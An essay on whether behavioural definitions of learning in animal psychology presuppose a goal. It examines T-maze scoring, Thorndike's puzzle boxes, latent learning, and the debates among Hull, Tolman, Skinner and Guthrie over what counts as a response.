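# Whether behavioural definitions of learning presuppose a goal

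## What it means for a definition of learning to presuppose a goal

In experimental psychology, learning is a lasting change in what an animal does, or can do, that results from its experience. Experimenters cannot observe that change directly, so they set the animal a task, score its behaviour on each trial, and count the task as learned once the scores reach a level fixed in advance, such as nine correct choices in ten. This level is called the performance criterion. A definition based on it is behavioural because observers can apply it by watching the animal, without asking what the animal thinks or feels. Behaviourism, which dominated American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century, aimed to state the whole science in behavioural terms.

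The word "correct" in the definition is awkward because a choice is correct relative to some result, and in most experiments the animal also appears to be seeking that result. Critics of behaviourism argued that the definition therefore relies on a goal, that nobody can specify a goal without saying what the animal wants and believes, and that behaviourists still depend on the mental vocabulary they set out to avoid. Each of these steps needs its own argument, and the word "presuppose" tends to obscure the differences between them.

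### One run, three descriptions

A hungry rat starts at the south end of a T-maze, a corridor that runs north to a junction with a west arm and an east arm. Food lies in the east arm. At first the rat goes east about half the time. Some days later it goes east on nine runs out of ten, and the experimenter records that it has learned the maze.

An observer of one of those late runs could report that the rat turned right, that it reached the food place, or that it went where it expected food. All three reports can be true of the same run, but they commit the observer to different claims.

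A right turn is a movement, meaning behaviour described by the motion of the body alone, so the description would be just as true of a rat turning right on an empty floor. Reaching the food place is an achievement, meaning behaviour described by its result, however the animal brings it about. A rat reaches the food whether it limps there or swims there through a flooded corridor. The philosopher D. W. Hamlyn, whose argument appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, used the example of posting a letter, which people do with many different series of movements, and no fixed rule picks out which series count. The difference is easy to miss in the T-maze because a rat starting from the south can reach the food only by turning right. If the rat started from the opposite side, a right turn would take it away from the food.

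The report that the rat went where it expected food is an intentional description, which means it describes what a creature wants, believes or expects. (Philosophers call any state that is about something "intentional", whether or not anyone does anything on purpose.) Suppose the experimenter removes the food overnight, and the rat runs east and finds an empty dish. The rat has not reached food, but it may well have gone where it expected some.

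Intentional descriptions are also referentially opaque, which means that replacing one phrase with another that refers to the same thing can make a true description false. Suppose Ana wants to thank the neighbour who returned her wallet, but doesn't know that he also scratched her car. If she thanks him, she thanks the man who scratched her car. But it would be wrong to say that she *wants* to thank the man who scratched her car, at least if the sentence is supposed to report how she sees things. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) takes this failure of substitution as one of two working marks of intentional language, while admitting that philosophers have no agreed formal criterion.

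The same is true of the rat. Suppose a technician painted the east arm on Tuesday. A rat that reached the east arm also reached the arm painted on Tuesday, but it doesn't follow that the rat expects food in the arm painted on Tuesday. It is also not obvious how to describe where the rat expects food. It might expect food to its right, near the window, or wherever it last ate. These are different expectations, even when they all lead the rat down the same arm.

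Between reports of achievement and reports of expectation are goal-directed descriptions, in which behaviour varies so as to reach an end state, and whether or how the animal represents that end is left open. A single run cannot support such a description, because the observer needs to know what the rat does when something gets in the way. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), Clark Hull, a behaviourist at Yale, quoted a comparison with raindrops. Virtually every drop eventually reaches the sea, and one could say, anthropomorphising, that this is its purpose. But a drop that runs into a hollow with no outlet stays there, whereas a rat that finds a hurdle across the east arm will probably climb it. Some cases fall in between. In *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, Ayers (1984) gives the example of a furnace on a thermostat, which keeps a house near a set temperature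 but has only one way of doing so. If someone leaves the doors open, it burns until the fuel runs out.

The score of nine in ten measures performance, what the rat does on a given occasion, whereas learning is what the rat has acquired. A trained rat that has been fed until it is full may dawdle in the corridor, though few people would say it had forgotten the way. The standard evidence for this distinction comes from the psychologist Edward Tolman, working with C. H. Honzik. One group of rats spent ten days in a maze without any food reward, and when food then appeared, their running improved abruptly. Tolman concluded that these rats must have been learning all along, and that reward affects whether an animal shows what it has learned (Ormrod, 2008). The influential behaviourist B. F. Skinner criticised this way of talking in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950), where he described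 the move from "getting out of a box faster" to a hidden process behind it as a refuge from the data.

### What behaviourists wanted, and what critics thought they had kept

Behaviourism began as a complaint about method. Psychologists had been training people to observe and report their own conscious states, and when two laboratories disagreed, each could blame the other's observers. In his manifesto, *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), John B. Watson proposed abandoning this method. Psychology would instead aim to predict and control behaviour, by predicting responses from stimuli and inferring stimuli from responses. It would never use terms like "consciousness", "mind" or "mental states".

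Later behaviourists agreed on the need for public evidence but on little else. Watson had defined responses as muscle contractions and gland secretions. Tolman (1922), in *A New Formula for Behaviorism*, replied that this was physiology, and noted that Watson also thought a person ignorant of glands and muscles could write an accurate study of the emotions. Tolman's own units were acts such as sniffing, sitting and galloping. His 1948 paper on "cognitive maps" is known as a break with behaviourism, but Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disputes that reading. Hull wanted definitions exact enough to use in proofs, and offered a miniature system of eighteen definitions, six postulates and thirteen theorems. Skinner preferred a simpler approach and defined learning as a change in the probability of a response. In his view, if we explain a rat's run by saying that it expects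 food, we then have to explain the expectation instead.

Critics found goals in this supposedly goal-free science. Some of the evidence is in the wording. Watson starts from the claim that organisms adjust to their environment, and says these adjustments may be "very adequate" or hardly adequate at all. Skinner, in a late remark reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, objected to calling the process trial and error because the animal "need not be trying to do anything", but immediately added that "my rats learned from their successes". This leaves unclear what the rats succeeded at if they were not trying to do anything. Skinner had asked other psychologists a similar question in 1950, about the definition of learning as improvement: "Improvement in what? And from whose point of view?"

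Describing behaviour as adequate or successful does not require assuming that the animal has a goal. Watson can call a bird's behaviour adequate because the bird survives, and Skinner can call a lever press a success because food followed it, whether or not the animal was aiming at those outcomes.

Dennett's charge is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the experiments and would stand even if behaviourists had chosen their words perfectly. Dennett imagines a mathematician strapped into a box and able to move only his head. In front of him are a card with the question of how much seven times five is and, within reach of his forehead, two buttons labelled "35" and "34". He gets a few shocks to the feet and then hears the sound "Answer now!" Dennett predicts that mathematicians will press "35" significantly often, even before any training. The prediction mentions only a sound and a head movement,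 but nobody would have thought of it without assuming that the man can read and do arithmetic, and that he wants the shocks to stop. Because the box leaves him only one way to act sensibly, a regularity about what he believes and wants looks like a regularity about sounds and head movements. Dennett says the box in which Skinner trained rats to press a bar "merely masks" the intentional in the same way. The same charge can be made against the T-maze, where a hungry rat has one correct turn to make for food.

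Other critics objected to the form of behaviourist explanation. The philosopher Charles Taylor held that explaining behaviour by its goal must include how the agent sees the situation. Ayers thinks such critics have attacked a caricature, which seems partly right. Watson's own examples of behaviour include building skyscrapers and writing books, which are clearly more than twitches. Behaviourists were interested in purposive action from early on, but they disagreed with the critics about how to describe it.

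### Three claims under one word

So what might someone mean by saying that the T-maze definition presupposes a goal? There are at least three candidates.

- The definition needs a standard of success: something has to settle which outcomes count.
- The definition needs a goal-directed description of the learner: the rat's behaviour has to vary so as to reach the food, whatever is going on inside the rat.
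- The definition needs an intentional description of the learner: the rat has to want the food and expect to find it in the east arm.

A score of "nine correct" requires a decision that east counts as correct, and the experimenter makes that decision. East is the scored outcome, the result the experimenter counts as success whether or not the rat is pursuing it. The learner's goal is the outcome, if any, that the rat itself acts to achieve. Experimenters usually pick rewards that their animals will work for, so the two tend to coincide and are easy to confuse.

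Dennett's substitution test helps to distinguish them. If the rat entered the correct arm nine times in ten, and the correct arm is the one painted on Tuesday, then the rat entered the arm painted on Tuesday nine times in ten. The statement stays true after the substitution, so by this test, at least, the bare criterion is not an intentional description of the rat. Reports often say "chose" instead of "entered", which suggests that the animal weighed its options, but the count is the same with either verb.

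A definition of learning can therefore require a standard of success without requiring the learner to have wants or expectations. For example, a clockwork cart could meet the criterion in the same maze. Whenever it ends up in the east arm, the experimenter tightens a spring that pulls its steering slightly to the right, and after enough runs it goes east nine times in ten. The spring explains this change without any appeal to wants or expectations. A critic could reasonably object that the cart has not really learned anything. In that case, learning must involve something that the criterion leaves out, and the critic still has to say what this is and show that it is intentional.

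Hull's system gives a less fanciful example. Hull defines a correct reaction as a behaviour sequence that results in reinforcement, and an incorrect one as a sequence that results in extinction, the weakening of a trained tendency when reinforcement fails to follow. A reinforcer is roughly an event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Hull then derives, as a theorem, that one mechanical process of association can produce both correct and incorrect reactions. Suppose an animal repeatedly reacts in the presence of two stimuli, and only one of them, together with the reaction, brings food. Both stimuli become associated with the reaction. When the animal later meets each stimulus alone, reacting to the effective one still brings food, so that reaction is correct. Reacting to the other brings nothing and the tendency fades, so that reaction is incorrect. Hull's definition gives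 "correct" a definite meaning without mentioning anything the animal expects.

Hull, however, makes correctness depend on what reinforces the animal rather than on what the experimenter wants. If the T-maze rat has just eaten its fill, an experimenter can still score a run to the east as correct, but if the food no longer reinforces anything, the run is not correct in Hull's sense. Skinner's definition has no standard of success. It refers to a change in the probability of a response, such as turning right, whether or not anyone approves of that response. So even the weakest of the three claims holds for definitions that use a word like "correct", but may fail for others.

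The claim about goal-directed description is the contested one. Tolman and like-minded behaviourists thought that persistence towards an end was visible in behaviour, and that a psychologist could describe it without ascribing any mental state. Dennett, writing about a chess computer, asserts that the goals of a goal-directed system "must be specified Intentionally, just like desires". If Dennett is right, anyone who needs a goal-directed description of the rat also needs an intentional one, so the last two claims are either both true or both false. If Tolman is right, the claims are separate, and a definition could presuppose that the learner has a goal without presupposing anything about what it wants or expects.

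### What the definition means and what its designer guessed

Another good observation, from Dennett, supports the critics. He remarks that experimental psychologists of every school would struggle to devise their experiments without intentional expectations about the animals. Everyone knows, without having studied mice in mazes, what a mouse will do if it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at the other. The designer of the T-maze relied on the same sort of knowledge. She kept the rat hungry because she thought it would then want food, and she used two arms that she thought it could tell apart.

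The experimenter's guess about what rats want influenced how she designed the experiment, but it is not part of what "nine correct in ten" means. If she had chosen the reward and layout at random and happened to get food and a T-maze, the rat could have made the same runs and met the same criterion. A definition can therefore be useful because of a guess about what rats want, even if it doesn't include that guess.

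The guess becomes harder to set aside once she goes beyond the count and says what the rat has learned. It may have learned to turn right, to get to the food, or where to expect food. Nine good runs from the south fit all three descriptions equally well, but the descriptions lead to different predictions about a rat that starts from the north, meets a hurdle, or finds the dish empty.

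## How learning is scored, and where a standard of success enters

An experimenter who reports nine correct runs in ten has decided what to measure, what counts as an error, how high to set the threshold, and what score to expect from an untrained animal. Most of these are ordinary statistical decisions, but the decision about what counts as an error, or about whatever is scored instead of errors, introduces a standard of success.

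### Thorndike's clock

Some of the earliest scores of animal learning were times rather than counts of errors. In *Animal intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) reprinted experiments from 1898 in which he shut hungry cats in boxes with food outside. A cat could open the door from inside, for example by clawing at a loop or turning a button. Thorndike recorded how long the cat took to get out, put it back in, and plotted the times in order. A young cat, number 12, took 160 seconds to escape from box A on its first trial. Its next four times were 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds, and each of the last nine of its 24 trials took ten seconds or less.

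Thorndike looked at how steeply the cat's escape times fell, and set no threshold at which the cat counted as having learned. A gradual fall from 300 seconds to a steady six or eight, over twenty or thirty trials, meant that the association was hard to form, and a similar fall within about five trials meant that it was easy.

A falling curve looks like progress because Thorndike stopped the clock when the cat got out. If he had timed how long each cat took to sit down, the same trials would have given a different curve, perhaps a rising one. He also counted a trial as a failure if the cat had not opened the door after ten or fifteen minutes, in which case he took it out and left a gap in the curve. Four of the five cats he tried in box F failed to learn the way out, as did five of the eight in box G, which had a thumb latch. These cats may have learned a good deal about the boxes, such as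 which bars were loose, but the times would not have shown it.

Thorndike wrote that the times measure the association "provided the animal surely wants to get out at once", and he thought hunger made this almost certain. It was less certain for two of his cats, one old and one unusually sluggish. They struggled little or not at all at first, and he had to let them out and feed them a few times before they would try. Until then, slow times would have reflected their motivation more than their learning. So Thorndike needed an assumption about what the cat wanted in order to treat the times as a measure of learning, though not to record them.

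### From runs to a criterion

The T-maze gives a simpler score, because each run ends in one arm or the other. Suppose an untrained rat is as likely to go west as east, and that no run affects the next. Ten runs can then go in 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely ways. Ten of these contain exactly nine runs to the east and one contains ten, so the probability of nine or more is

(10 + 1) / 1,024 = 11/1,024 ≈ 1.1%.

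This looks safe, but few experimenters would stop after ten runs. If the rat gets ten separate blocks of ten, the probability that at least one block meets the criterion is

1 − (1 − 11/1,024)^10 ≈ 10%.

If the experimenter accepts any ten consecutive runs, so that runs 4 to 13 count as well as runs 1 to 10, an untrained rat has roughly a 30% chance of passing at some point in the same hundred runs. The experimenter therefore has to specify both the "nine in ten" criterion and how many chances the rat gets to meet it.

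The assumption that chance is one half needs checking too. Before any training, a rat might already tend to turn right, and if it does so seven times in ten, it will meet the criterion in about 15% of blocks. The threshold can also be too strict. A trained rat that goes east on 80% of its runs will meet it in only about 38% of blocks. Whether such a rat has learned the maze depends partly on how strict a criterion the experimenter sets.

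Nine or more runs to the west are exactly as improbable by chance as nine or more to the east, so a rat that went west that often would also have given good evidence that it was no longer choosing at random. A statistician who knew nothing about the food would treat the two rats alike. The experimenter calls the rat that went east trained and the other a failure because she put the food in the east arm.

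In longer mazes, the usual error is entering a blind alley. Whether an alley is blind depends partly on the walls, but the box with the food in it is often a dead end as well, so a "blind" alley has to be something like a dead end other than the one the experimenter chose. For *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), Philip Jensen built a maze of seven linked hexagons, which he could leave with every alley open. In that condition, the maze had no blind alleys, and it had no correct path until he put food in it. Adding the food made an unlimited number of routes correct without any change to the walls.

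Jensen scored his rats by distance, counting one "stretch" each time a rat's whole body entered another straight section, even one it had already visited. The count itself is about as neutral as a measure can be, but eight stretches was a perfect score because that was the shortest way to the food. A researcher interested in how thoroughly rats explore could have treated higher counts as better.

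Experimenters can therefore keep counting errors even when there is little reason to believe that the animal is pursuing the end state they chose.

### Rats with no reason to hurry

Tolman and Honzik did this in their 1930 experiment. Three groups of hungry rats ran a maze of fourteen T-shaped units. One group found food at the end from the first day, a second never did, and the third found it only from day 11. For the first ten days, the experimenters scored "errors" on the way to a box that was empty for most of the rats. An unrewarded rat that entered a blind alley missed no food, though getting out of the maze may have been worth something to it.

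The error rate of the rats that always found food fell steadily. The rats that never found any improved over 17 days, "but not by much", according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on the original data. The group that switched improved sharply on day 12. On day 11 these rats had come across the food only after finishing the run, so day 12 was the first time the discovery could affect their route. They soon did as well as the rats that had found food all along, and then slightly better.

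A rat cannot have learned fourteen turns from one meal, so Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning all along. H. C. Blodgett had drawn the same conclusion from a similar experiment in 1929 and introduced the term "latent learning" for learning that does not show in performance. The result also supports Thorndike's proviso about motivation. A score for reaching an outcome reflects learning only when the animal has a use for that outcome.

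Psychologists have disputed almost every part of this reading. One objection is that the learning may not have been very latent. Jensen reports that when Reynolds repeated Blodgett's experiment, the rats' performance improved before any food appeared. Rats can learn to avoid blind alleys in as little as fifteen minutes. Tolman and Honzik's never-fed rats also improved slightly, so the unrewarded rats' behaviour did change, though much less than it could have.

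The comparison between the groups is also weaker than it looks. Tolman and Honzik took their three groups from two different studies. Jensen thinks Blodgett's design has a deeper problem, because by the time of the comparison the rats fed from the start differ from the others in hunger, handling and familiarity with the maze, and no control group can match them on everything. He prefers a design in which rats explore freely before the test, because control rats can then spend the same time in a different maze.

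Other critics accepted the sudden improvement but explained it without any hidden knowledge. Meehl and MacCorquodale proposed that the unrewarded rats formed a slightly stronger habit of taking the correct turn than the wrong one. When the rats found food, the maze itself began to arouse a drive for food, which added to their hunger. On this theory, the tendency to make a turn is the strength of the habit multiplied by the strength of the drive. Suppose, for illustration, that the two habits have strengths of 0.5 and 0.4. If the drive is 1, the tendencies differ by 0.1, but if the drive rises to 3, they differ by 0.3. So the rats make far fewer errors the next day, although their habits have barely changed.

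Jensen tested another explanation, which he and his supervisor M. R. Denny favoured: a rat stuck briefly in a blind alley becomes sated with its sights and smells, and so comes to avoid it. In each experiment, some rats explored the test maze for six hours over two days while others spent the time in a smaller maze. All the rats then ran sixteen trials with food. When the maze had blind alleys during exploration, the explorers did better in the test (significant at the 1% level). When Jensen blocked off the blind alleys during exploration, leaving only the correct path, the explorers had no advantage. They had none in the fully open maze either.

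This is a problem for the view that exploring rats build up a general picture of the maze, since rats in the open maze had plenty of opportunity to do so. But the first two experiments used only 21 rats each, so finding no difference isn't strong evidence that there was none. The rats that explored only the correct path also met blind alleys for the first time during the test. More recent work supports at least Jensen's claim that the kind of exploration matters. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) describes experiments in which latent learning appeared whether or not doors stopped the rats from turning back, but the design of the earlier exposure strongly affected how the rats learned once there was a reward.

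Tolman's own explanation was that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze and expected certain places to lead to others. This would be an intentional description, but latent learning doesn't seem to require it. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found persistent errors, including the claims that behavioural theories could not explain these experiments and that the map was the only explanation. Some of the other evidence for the map has also weakened. In another well-known experiment by Tolman and colleagues, rats whose usual route was blocked seemed to choose a new path leading directly towards the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of attempts to repeat this experiment, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of such shortcuts.

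These objections mostly concern what the rats had acquired and how, and don't dispute that the score depends on motivation. Meehl and MacCorquodale include this dependence in their equation, and a theory without it would be hard to reconcile with the data. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie held that animals learn whatever they last did in a situation, and that a reward matters only because it takes them out of that situation. As Jensen points out, this suggests that rats behind one-way doors should do equally well with or without food, but they don't.

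But an animal can have a use for an outcome without wanting it under some description. An experimenter can specify hunger by the number of hours since the last meal, and Meehl and MacCorquodale's explanation never mentions what the rat expects. Latent learning shows that experimenters must assume something about motivation before treating a score as a measure of learning, but not that the assumption has to be about wants and beliefs.

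### Defining learning without a score

Perhaps the trouble comes from defining learning by task performance at all. Several psychologists have proposed general definitions that do not mention a task, a correct choice or a threshold. The most carefully worked out, in De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors's *What is learning?* (2013), defines learning as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment.

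They use these terms broadly. "Behaviour" covers any observable response, including salivation, electrical activity in the brain, and even conscious thought, which only the organism itself can observe. A "regularity" is anything more than a single stimulus or response at a single moment, such as a recurring sound, two stimuli that occur together, or a lever press followed by food. Someone who jumps at one loud bang has not learned anything. The regularity also has to cause the change in behaviour. For example, babies close their hands when something touches their palms, and this reflex disappears as they grow. The babies have learned if it disappears because people have touched their palms so often, but not if the cause is genetically programmed changes in the brain. In principle, researchers could find out by varying how often they touch babies' palms.

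This definition doesn't mention a correct response. De Houwer and colleagues also call learning "ontogenetic adaptation", the adaptation of an individual to its environment during its lifetime, by analogy with the adaptation of species through evolution. The word might suggest a standard of success, because biologists normally use it for something that helped its bearers survive or reproduce. But De Houwer and colleagues state that the changes need not improve the organism's dealings with its environment. On their definition, a child who cries at the sight of any white coat after several painful injections has learned, even if the crying helps nobody. So "adaptation" here seems to mean only that regularities in the environment produced the change, and the definition would lose nothing without the word.

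Latent learning is harder for De Houwer and colleagues to explain. They reasonably point out that a cause need not come immediately before its effect. The rats' experience on the first ten days can be the cause of their improvement on day 12, with the food as a further condition for that effect. But they also hold that nobody can say that learning has occurred until behaviour has changed at least once. Up to day 10, the rats that would soon find food and the rats that never would had received the same treatment. By day 12, an observer could say that the first group had learned the maze during the days without food, but could credit the second group with only its slight improvement. It seems odd that what a rat has already learned should depend on whether it is later fed.

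In *Learning*, Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026) raise a version of this objection, which they call the "behavioral silence" problem. They argue that purely behavioural definitions describe learned behaviour, the product of learning, and leave out the process. De Houwer would probably accept that such definitions describe the product. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, he said that his definition treats learning "as learned behavior", because different systems probably store information in different ways.

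Lövdén and colleagues propose instead that learning is a system's processing of information from its environment, where this changes what the system could do and how it reacts to that information. This definition correctly counts the never-fed rats as having learned the maze, because they could have run it efficiently if someone had given them a reason to. But it also means that observers can't identify learning just by looking at changes in behaviour. They have to know what the animal would do under other conditions, which usually means creating those conditions for it or for a similar animal.

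This definition doesn't require success either, since what a system could do may change for better or worse. A critic might object that the word "information" makes the definition intentional, because in everyday speech information is about something. Lövdén and colleagues admit that the word "opens a can of worms", but they base their use of it on information theory, where information consists of statistical relations between signals and conditions, and a signal can carry it without anyone believing anything. If they keep to that sense, the definition is not obviously intentional.

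The definition by De Houwer and colleagues originally applied only to organisms. Burgos (2018), in *Is a Nervous System Necessary for Learning?*, observed that most behavioural definitions have this restriction and so tend to exclude machines. De Houwer and Hughes (2022), in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups*, removed the restriction and counted any system as learning if regularities in its environment change how it responds to a stimulus. As *Machine Psychology* (2024) explains, they replaced "response" with "state transition", a change in a system's state, so that the definition would fit things that don't behave in the ordinary sense. The Association for Psychological Science gives the example of a corn plant whose genes respond to dehydration by prompting its cells to keep more water, and the plant becomes more resistant to drought. A school of fish can likewise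 learn to avoid a shipwreck where its leaders have repeatedly met sharks, even though the fish at the back are only following the ones in front. De Houwer also suggests that evolution could count as learning by a species.

If a corn plant's genes can learn, learning does not require wants or expectations. But a critic who thinks it does will say that the genes only respond, and that the definition is too broad. De Houwer and Hughes cannot settle this by definition, because the dispute is partly about whether such cases count as learning. They can reply that their definition does exclude some changes, such as those made by damaging or programming a system. This may rule out the clockwork cart in the T-maze, because the experimenter tightens its spring by hand. The case for learning would be stronger if the cart tightened its own spring whenever it bumped into a peg in the east arm, even though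 this would not make the cart want the east arm.

Some general definitions include a standard of success. In *What is Learning?*, Davies treats a change in a system as a better example of learning the more it is, among other things, "for the purpose of more effective future action". This raises Skinner's question about improvement, since someone has to say what the action should be effective at, and also whose purpose it is. The usual computer science definition of a learning system, which *Evolutionary Connectionism* takes from Tom Mitchell, also requires improvement at some task.

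Definitions in terms of knowledge have a different standard of success. *An associative account of collective learning* (2025), for instance, describes learning as the process by which organisms acquire knowledge about their environment through experience. Knowledge has to be true, so learning in this sense requires being right about the world. But a rat could know where the food is and have no interest in it. Defining learning this way therefore involves an intentional description but doesn't presuppose a goal.

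### Learning with nothing to get right

Habituation and Pavlovian conditioning, two of the most familiar forms of learning, raise few of these problems. In habituation, a response weakens because the same stimulus keeps recurring, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. In Pavlovian conditioning, a response changes because two stimuli occur together, as when a dog begins to salivate at a light because food has regularly followed it.

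Experimenters need measurements and thresholds here as well. They might count a response as habituated once it falls below half its original strength. For the dog, De Houwer and colleagues suggest a comparison with another condition in which the light and the food appear just as often, but not together. If the dog salivates more when they are paired, the difference is due to the pairing and not to repeated feeding alone. But an experimenter can do all this without calling any response correct. The food also arrives whether or not the dog salivates, so the dog doesn't have to bring about any outcome to get a good score.

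The test for learning doesn't include whether the learned behaviour benefits the animal. The experimenter would get the same result if salivating did the dog no good at all. Animals may well have evolved to learn in these ways because salivating helps a dog digest its food and ignoring a harmless clock saves effort.

A critic could also reply that the dog salivates because it now expects food, but an expectation is not a goal. Researchers can apply the test, and explain the result this way, without mentioning anything the dog is trying to achieve. De Houwer and colleagues take this kind of explanation seriously. They cite research that found very little evidence of conditioning in people who were unaware of how the events were related, and they mention theories that conditioning depends on forming propositions, such as "the light means food". These theories may be true, but they explain the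 change in behaviour, and De Houwer and colleagues argue that researchers should identify the change first and leave its explanation open.

So not every behavioural definition of learning presupposes a goal, or even needs a standard of success. The thesis could still be true of the critics' own examples, in which animals learn to do something, such as find food in a maze or get out of a box. Psychologists call this operant or instrumental conditioning. But De Houwer and colleagues define it without a success term too, as a change in behaviour due to a relation between a behaviour and a stimulus. Their definition applies when a rat presses a lever more often because food has followed its presses, and nobody has to call the presses correct for it to apply.

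To apply this definition, though, experimenters have to know when the same behaviour has occurred again, which can be hard. Thorndike's Box Z had nothing inside for the cat to operate. He let some cats out whenever they licked themselves, and others whenever they scratched themselves. The cats learned to do this soon after he put them in, but over time the licks shrank to a quick turn of the head and one or two movements of the tongue, and the scratches to a brief wave of the paw. Thorndike did not know why, but he still had to decide each time whether the movement counted as a lick or a scratch.

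## Which movements count as the same response

In Box Z, Thorndike had to decide whether a flick of the tongue was still a lick, and the same difficulty comes up for every response that psychologists count. Suppose a rat presses a lever for food 20 times on Monday: 5 times with its left paw, 5 with its right and 10 with its nose. On Friday it presses 40 times: 25 with the left paw, 10 with the right and 5 with the nose. If the response is pressing the lever, it has become twice as frequent. If the response is pressing it with the left paw, it has become five times as frequent. If the response is pressing it with the nose, it has become half as frequent, and the food does not seem to have reinforced it.

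An experimenter who reports that "the response" became more frequent has already decided which movements count as the same response. Guthrie, Tolman and Skinner each had a different rule for this.

### Muscles or results

Guthrie thought psychologists should study movements. In his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *Psychological Facts and Psychological Theory* (1946), he complained that most of them measured learning by what the animal accomplished. He compared this to a chemist describing a reaction mainly in terms of money, and pointed out that nerves run to the animal's muscles, not to the lever. His own law of learning mentions neither reward nor success. According to the 1952 version in Appalachian State University's *Guthrie's Learning Principle*, a movement that has accompanied a combination of stimuli will tend to follow when that combination recurs.

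Guthrie used the word "act" for behaviour picked out by its result, such as getting out of a box. He thought that an animal learns each movement in a single trial, and that a skill takes practice only because it involves many different movements, each tied to its own circumstances. This would explain why learning curves slope. If a rat in Tolman and Honzik's fourteen-unit maze learned different junctions on different days, its total errors would fall gradually even though it learned each junction all at once.

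Tolman thought muscle movements were the wrong unit for psychology. In an autobiography reprinted in Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), he recalls rejecting Watson's approach as "muscle-twitchism". He proposed to define a response by how it rearranges the animal's relation to its surroundings or to its own internal states. He called behaviour described this way "molar", and the underlying muscle contractions and gland secretions "molecular". He also thought molar behaviour was purposive, partly because it is "docile", meaning that it readily becomes better at reaching an end through learning.

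Skinner argued in *The Generic Nature of the Concepts of Stimulus and Response* (1935) that a response is a class of movements, and that experimenters have to find out which class to use by trying a definition and seeing whether the counts change in an orderly way. If an experimenter counts every movement that pushes the lever down, she may get a smooth curve as the rat learns. If she counts only presses with the left paw at a certain angle, the curve will probably be ragged, because the rat keeps switching to other ways of pressing. Skinner later called such a class an operant and defined it by its effect on the environment.

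Behaviourists did not always keep these definitions apart. According to Ayers, the psychologist Sigmund Koch complained that they never settled what "response" meant. They sometimes used the word for a physical movement and sometimes for something like a bar press, whatever movements went into it.

### What lever presses have in common

A rat can press a lever with either paw, with its nose, or by sitting on it. These movements use different muscles, so no single pattern of contractions is necessary for a press. No pattern is sufficient either, because the contractions that bring a paw down on the lever would bring it down on the floor if the rat were standing a few centimetres to the left.

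In his address, Guthrie noted that an animal cannot extend a leg that is already extended, and he blamed some ambiguous conditioning results on experimenters who gave their signal without regard to the leg's position. He concluded that psychologists should pay more attention to posture. It also follows that an animal starting from a different posture needs different muscle contractions to get the same result.

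A list of every combination of posture and muscle contraction that presses the lever would have no obvious end. The only way to decide whether a new combination belonged on it would be to see whether the lever went down, so the person making the list would still be classifying movements by their result.

Counting movements raises the same problem. Guthrie and his colleague George Horton spent two winters watching cats escape from a puzzle box, recording them in notes, photographs and some film. Even so, Guthrie admitted, they often doubted whether a sequence of movements was substantially the same as an earlier one. No two sequences are exactly alike, so an observer has to decide how much difference to ignore. Skinner's point that a response is a class therefore applies to Guthrie's movements too. But a switch under the lever can sort presses from other behaviour automatically, whereas Guthrie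 and Horton had to judge similarity themselves.

### Swimming, wading and turning

If a rat in a maze learned a series of limb movements, forcing it to use different ones should disrupt the habit. D. A. Macfarlane tested this in *The Role of Kinesthesis in Maze Learning* (1930) by switching rats between swimming through a flooded maze and wading through it over a raised floor, which require very different leg movements. The change disturbed the rats briefly, but they kept to the correct path with few extra errors.

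Macfarlane's result is strong evidence against tying the habit to particular limb movements, but weaker evidence against tying it to movements in general. A swimming rat and a wading rat turn their heads and bodies the same way at each junction, in front of the same walls. The rats might therefore have learned a series of turns, which are still movements, though coarser than muscle twitches.

An experimenter can test whether a rat has learned a turn or a place by starting it from the other side. Suppose two rats have each learned to go east on every run from the south arm of the T-maze. The experimenter closes that arm, adds a fourth running north from the junction, and gives each rat ten runs from the north. She leaves no food in the east or west arm, so that food can't teach the rats anything new. The rat that learned to turn right goes west every time and scores zero, while the rat that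 learned to go to the food place goes east every time and scores ten.

The two rats had identical records when they started from the south. The first rat's score of zero doesn't mean it has forgotten anything. If the experimenter had scored right turns instead, the first rat would have got ten and the other zero.

A score of ten doesn't show whether the second rat has learned to go to a certain spot in the room or to head east wherever it is. To tell these apart, the experimenter could slide the maze east until the end of the west arm lies where the food used to be. A rat that had learned the spot should now go west, and one that had learned the direction should still go east.

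### Why laboratories disagreed

*The Analysis of Maze Learning* (1935) describes two ways to find out which sensory cues a rat relies on in a maze. An experimenter can change one sensory condition and see whether a trained rat runs differently, or whether rats learn a new maze faster or slower. Like the first method, the test from the north uses trained rats, but the best-known experiment on places and turns compared speeds of learning.

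Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. II*, started rats sometimes from one end of a raised, cross-shaped maze and sometimes from the other. Eight rats always found food in the same place, so they had to turn right from one start and left from the other. Another eight always found food by turning right, so the location of the food depended on the start. All eight rats in the first group had learned within eight trials. None in the second group learned as quickly, and five still had not reached the criterion of ten errorless runs in a row after 72 trials.

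Experiments disagreed about whether rats learn places more easily than turns. The result above appears to strongly support Tolman's view that they learn places, and Charles Taylor later used findings of this kind against stimulus-response theories. But experimenters elsewhere found that their rats learned turns as easily as places, or more easily. Psychologists had been working on the problem for fifty years when Gleitman (1963) described it for a general audience in *Place-Learning*.

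Restle (1957), in *Discrimination of cues in mazes*, explained much of the disagreement over whether rats learn places or turns. He argued that rats use whatever cues are relevant and are not place learners or turn learners by nature. How fast they learn depends on what proportion of the available cues is relevant to finding the food.

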